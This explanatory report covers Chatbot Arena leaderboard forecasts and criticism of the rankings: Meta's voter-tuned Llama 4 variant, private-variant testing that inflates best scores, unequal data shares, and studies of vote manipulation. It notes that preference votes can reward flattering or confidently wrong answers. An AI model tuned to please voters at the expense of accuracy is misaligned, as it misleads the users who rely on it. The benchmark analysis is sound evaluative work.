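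Forecasters can also become more confident quickly. On Good Judgment Open, the probability that Google would be first on 12 December 2025 rose from about 74% to 96% in a month. The outcomes of that question and of another for 13 November 2026 are undocumented. At one point, Good Judgment Open forecasters on the 2026 question gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13% and Chinese labs together 10%. Google had fallen 12 percentage points in a month, and OpenAI had risen 11.

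### How high the top score would go

No Metaculus question on record covers how high the leading score would rise. The nearest comparison is a Polymarket market on which lab would be the first to reach 1500 points by 30 June 2026. Under the rules given in Struct's *Will no company have an AI model hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena*, the market used scores with style control off, so a model could reach 1500 on the site's new default ranking without making its lab the winner. If no lab reached 1500 in time, the answer was "None by June 30". The winning answer is undocumented. The market was small, with 168 traders and a volume of $71,000 on the "None by June 30" option.

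By June 2026, traders were betting on the first score of the next model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series to join the leaderboard. Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* shows a price of 100% for a score of at least 1520 and 100% against a score of at least 1540. If those prices reflected a known result, the model entered with between 1520 and 1539 points, at least 33 more than Google's leading model had in February.

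Another set of markets covered the highest score any model would reach by the end of 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* listed the chances as 100% for 1500, 26.5% for 1550, 13% for 1600, 10.5% for 1650 and about 9% for 1700. The differences between these figures imply a 13.5% chance that the top score would end up between 1550 and 1599, 2.5% for 1600 to 1649 and about 1.5% for 1650 to 1699.

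It makes little sense for a score above 1700 to be six times as likely as one just below it. A model with 1700 points would be expected to win about 72% of its votes against one with 1540, and that 160-point gap is far bigger than any documented between the leader and the runner-up in 2025 or 2026. The likely cause of the odd pricing is a lack of trading, since the 1650 market had a volume of only $7,000. Betting against a very unlikely outcome ties up money for months for a small profit, so few traders bother to correct the price.

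## Criticism of the rankings since April 2025

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model with almost the same name ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. The ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version that Meta had tuned to please voters, and it was not the one people could download. Chatbot Arena's organisers responded in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the released version to the site and promised to tighten their policies. By 17 April neither version was among the five highest-ranked models.

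A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He added that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. His remark deserves some weight because Meta had done the tuning, although he had a motive to play down a ranking on which its released model had done poorly.

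### Private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions. At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch. These are unreleased versions of a model that a lab tests on the site without a public score.

The researchers combined records of about two million votes with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Chatbot Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so they also ran a script between January and March 2025. It collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. The site discards votes like these, so the script should not have affected the ranking. Models sometimes give wrong or vague answers about their origin, and the researchers could not attribute 14 of the variants they found. The table shows their results for the main text leaderboard.

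| Lab | Private variants found | Largest share of one day's comparisons for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | None | 16.2% |

The three months included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta's total may be unusually high. Rapid changes at the top suggest that other labs had also tested several models at once before then. In November 2024, Google's Gemini-Exp-1121 took first place only a week after Gemini-Exp-1114 did, with OpenAI briefly ahead in between. A lab can hardly develop two leading models in a week, so Google had probably been testing both at the same time, perhaps along with others.

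Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and one was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. The others were at Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo and MIT. The paper discloses that the project began when Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model seemed to appear too rarely on the site. Cohere therefore had a stake in the result, although anyone with a similar script could have checked the counts at the time.

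LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since 1 March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Yet it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this point. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private variants from academic labs.

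### Why the best of several scores is too high

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the votes into scores, assumes that the votes for each model are an unbiased sample. Testing several variants and publishing only the best score breaks this assumption.

Suppose a lab submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300, and each copy's measured score is equally likely to be 1290 or 1310. A single copy would average 1300. The higher of the two measured scores is 1310 unless both come out low, which happens one time in four, so it averages 1305. With four copies, the highest score averages almost 1309, so the lab gains points without improving its model.

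The same holds for any scores that vary by chance. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x, the probability that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the highest of N scores tends to be higher than a single score.

The Cohere team tried this on the real site in March 2025. It submitted two identical copies of its small Aya Vision model without telling the organisers, and they scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena answered that the identical copies' margins of error, around 20 to 27 points, overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the method relies on this noise, because a lab that can choose between two scores will publish the one that came out higher by chance.

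### How many points a lab can gain

The study's best-known figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation that drew the variants' scores from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. The revised paper still gives this figure in its main text, but an appendix reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the highest of 20 is 1.87. The two results therefore imply different standard deviations for the variants' scores, about 65 and 27 points.

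Chatbot Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The objection is sound, and the 100 points are not an estimate of what any lab gained.

The organisers ran their own simulation with identical copies of a model and real voting data, and estimated a gain of about 11 points when a lab tests 50 copies with 3,000 votes each. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case. It multiplies √(2 ln N), where N is the number of copies, by the standard error of a score, which is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. This approximation overestimates the gain. The exact average for 50 draws would be about 14 points, which is close to the organisers' estimate.

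The researchers and the organisers disagree more about variants that really differ. The Decoder reported that the researchers consider it unrealistic to assume identical variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives a gain of about 56 points for 50 variants. With 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so true differences account for 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the variance in the measured scores and the same share of the expected gain. About five of the 56 points are therefore luck, and the rest reflects a variant that voters do prefer. The organisers argue that helping a lab find such a model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

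They also point out that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, another 3,000 votes should cut the excess to about 5.5 points. The effect is therefore minor for most purposes, but the gap between first and second place is often small. Google led by only 7 points at the end of September 2025, so 11 lucky points could have put the runner-up first for a few weeks.

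The organisers changed one rule in response. If a lab tests more than ten models in parallel, the site marks the winner's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes cast after the release. Google's ten variants would not have triggered the rule. The study had recommended a limit on parallel testing, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. In their reply, the organisers accepted neither proposal and said that the site has always published results only for publicly available models.

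Under the April 2026 rules, the site can list a model after 1,000 votes, when the standard error of its score is about 11 points. If a lab picked the highest-scoring of ten identical copies at that stage, that copy's score would start about 17 points too high on average.

### Unequal shares of the data

Labs can also learn from the prompts that visitors send. A lab that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, together slightly more than the 38.5% for all the models that anyone can download.

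The organisers put the figure for downloadable models at 40.9%. They accused the study of undercounting because one of its headline numbers, 8.8%, left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose licences restrict their use. Adding together the revised paper's figures for both kinds of model largely resolves this dispute. In defence of the unequal shares, the organisers said they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

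The daily maximums in the table are weaker evidence. Each is the highest of many small samples, so it is too high, just as the best of several scores is. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 of 100 comparisons on 28 February 2025. Its margin of error is about nine percentage points, even before allowing for the day having been picked because its figure was the highest.

To find out whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on material containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5% without Arena data and slightly lower with it, at 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data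 seems to have taught the models what this kind of prompt calls for, without making them more knowledgeable.

LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed test with an AI judge, not human votes on Chatbot Arena. The 112% is not a measured gain on the leaderboard. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the site's rankings, at 98.6%, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on similar prompts. Such training could still plausibly produce a real gain, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

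Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. These models' scores then depended on old prompts, while the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through altered the final ranking. This problem affects the current leader less than older models, since the leader keeps receiving new votes. The organisers agreed to mark retired models clearly.

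### What voters reward

A fair count of votes would still measure only what voters like. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and do much less to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. One likely reason is that people often ask about things they don't know. They can see that an answer is clear, friendly and well organised, but checking whether it is correct takes work that the site does not require.

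The best direct evidence concerns length and formatting, whose effects style control tries to remove from the scores. The adjustment often changes little at the top. On 17 April 2025, according to the table Willison copied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with or without style control, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from a shared second place to fourth when it was applied. Style control cannot correct for confident mistakes or flattery unless they correlate with a feature it measures.

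The rankings also depend on what users ask. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents, and its users are disproportionately software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further, concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. They base this on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied private testing and access to data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not test whether persuasive wrong answers beat correct ones, so it does not establish their conclusion, though the suspicion is reasonable.

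Blind voting also has strengths. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that voters cannot favour a model for its reputation, and that a large, changing public judges the same fixed models for months. The paper is mainly about how people's standards rise over time. This need not distort the ranking, because in each vote one person judges both answers by the same standard.

### How few votes can change the leader

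Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking. In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to change the leader.

Both were upsets in which a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote influences a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss has nine times as much influence as a win.

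Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the leader in the same data by removing five votes or reversing three. Both teams used approximate searches, so changing even fewer votes might be enough.

These results are less damaging to the leaderboard than they sound. The two leading models were nearly tied, and both came from OpenAI, so a question about which lab was first would have had the same answer. Other rankings have this problem too: deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a similar ranking. The researchers also deliberately chose votes that would change the ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Across several datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes on average to put a lower-ranked model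 ahead by more than the margin of error.

A clear lead is much harder to overturn. If a leader has 10,000 votes, mostly from matchups with models of similar strength, reversing one vote moves its score by about 0.07 points. Erasing an 11-point lead would take roughly 160 reversals, or fewer if the reversed votes were between the leader and the runner-up.

That number is still small enough for deliberate manipulation to be a concern. Other research that Huang and colleagues review found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks. One of the studies on this problem, co-written by Chatbot Arena's founders, recommended user authentication, limits on voting and better detection of suspicious votes. The site already had some protections, including checks for bots and a cap on votes from one internet address.

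*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes. Each could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45, though models already near the top were harder to move. The experiments allowed for manipulated votes equal to about 10% of the data, which would take a very large operation on a site with millions of votes. The manipulated votes also did not have to get past the site's defences. The experiments show that manipulation is possible, but there is no documented case of a lab reaching first place this way.

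Another criticism concerns the formula used to compute the rankings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, then the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) argues that an assumption behind this rule fails on Chatbot Arena when models are similar. A model's score would then depend partly on which opponents the site drew for it, and labs with several related models on the site could gain or lose the most.

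### A company with the labs as customers

Chatbot Arena became a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 dispute, and raised $100 million in its first large funding round in May. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a profile on an investment firm's research site, describes the AI labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as the company's main customers. The labs use Chatbot Arena for publicity and to test unreleased models confidentially.

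The company that runs Chatbot Arena earns money from the organisations it ranks, and private testing is part of what it offers them. Strictly limiting private variants, or requiring every score to be published, would make that service less attractive. This is a conflict of interest, although private testing began before the company existed and there is no evidence that a payment has changed a rank. The company also has a strong commercial reason to protect its reputation, since a leaderboard that nobody trusts would be worth little to the labs.

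### Forecasting the leader and choosing a model

A forecasting question about first place resolves according to the published ranking, so forecasters have to account for the ranking's faults. A lab with many private variants has a better chance of finishing first than its latest public model suggests. Anonymous models on the site can give early warning of a new leader, as "anonymous-chatbot" did in August 2024, a week before OpenAI regained the lead. A new leader's score is more likely to fall than to rise as new votes arrive, especially if the lab chose the model from many candidates. When a question excludes preliminary scores, the model at the top of the page may not count.

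The same faults matter to someone choosing a model. In April 2025 a forecaster could have correctly expected a Meta model near the top, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its rank would have received a different version that voters liked much less. Even when the ranked and released versions are identical, a narrow lead means only that voters prefer the leader's answers slightly more than half the time. The developer would learn more by trying both models on the intended task.
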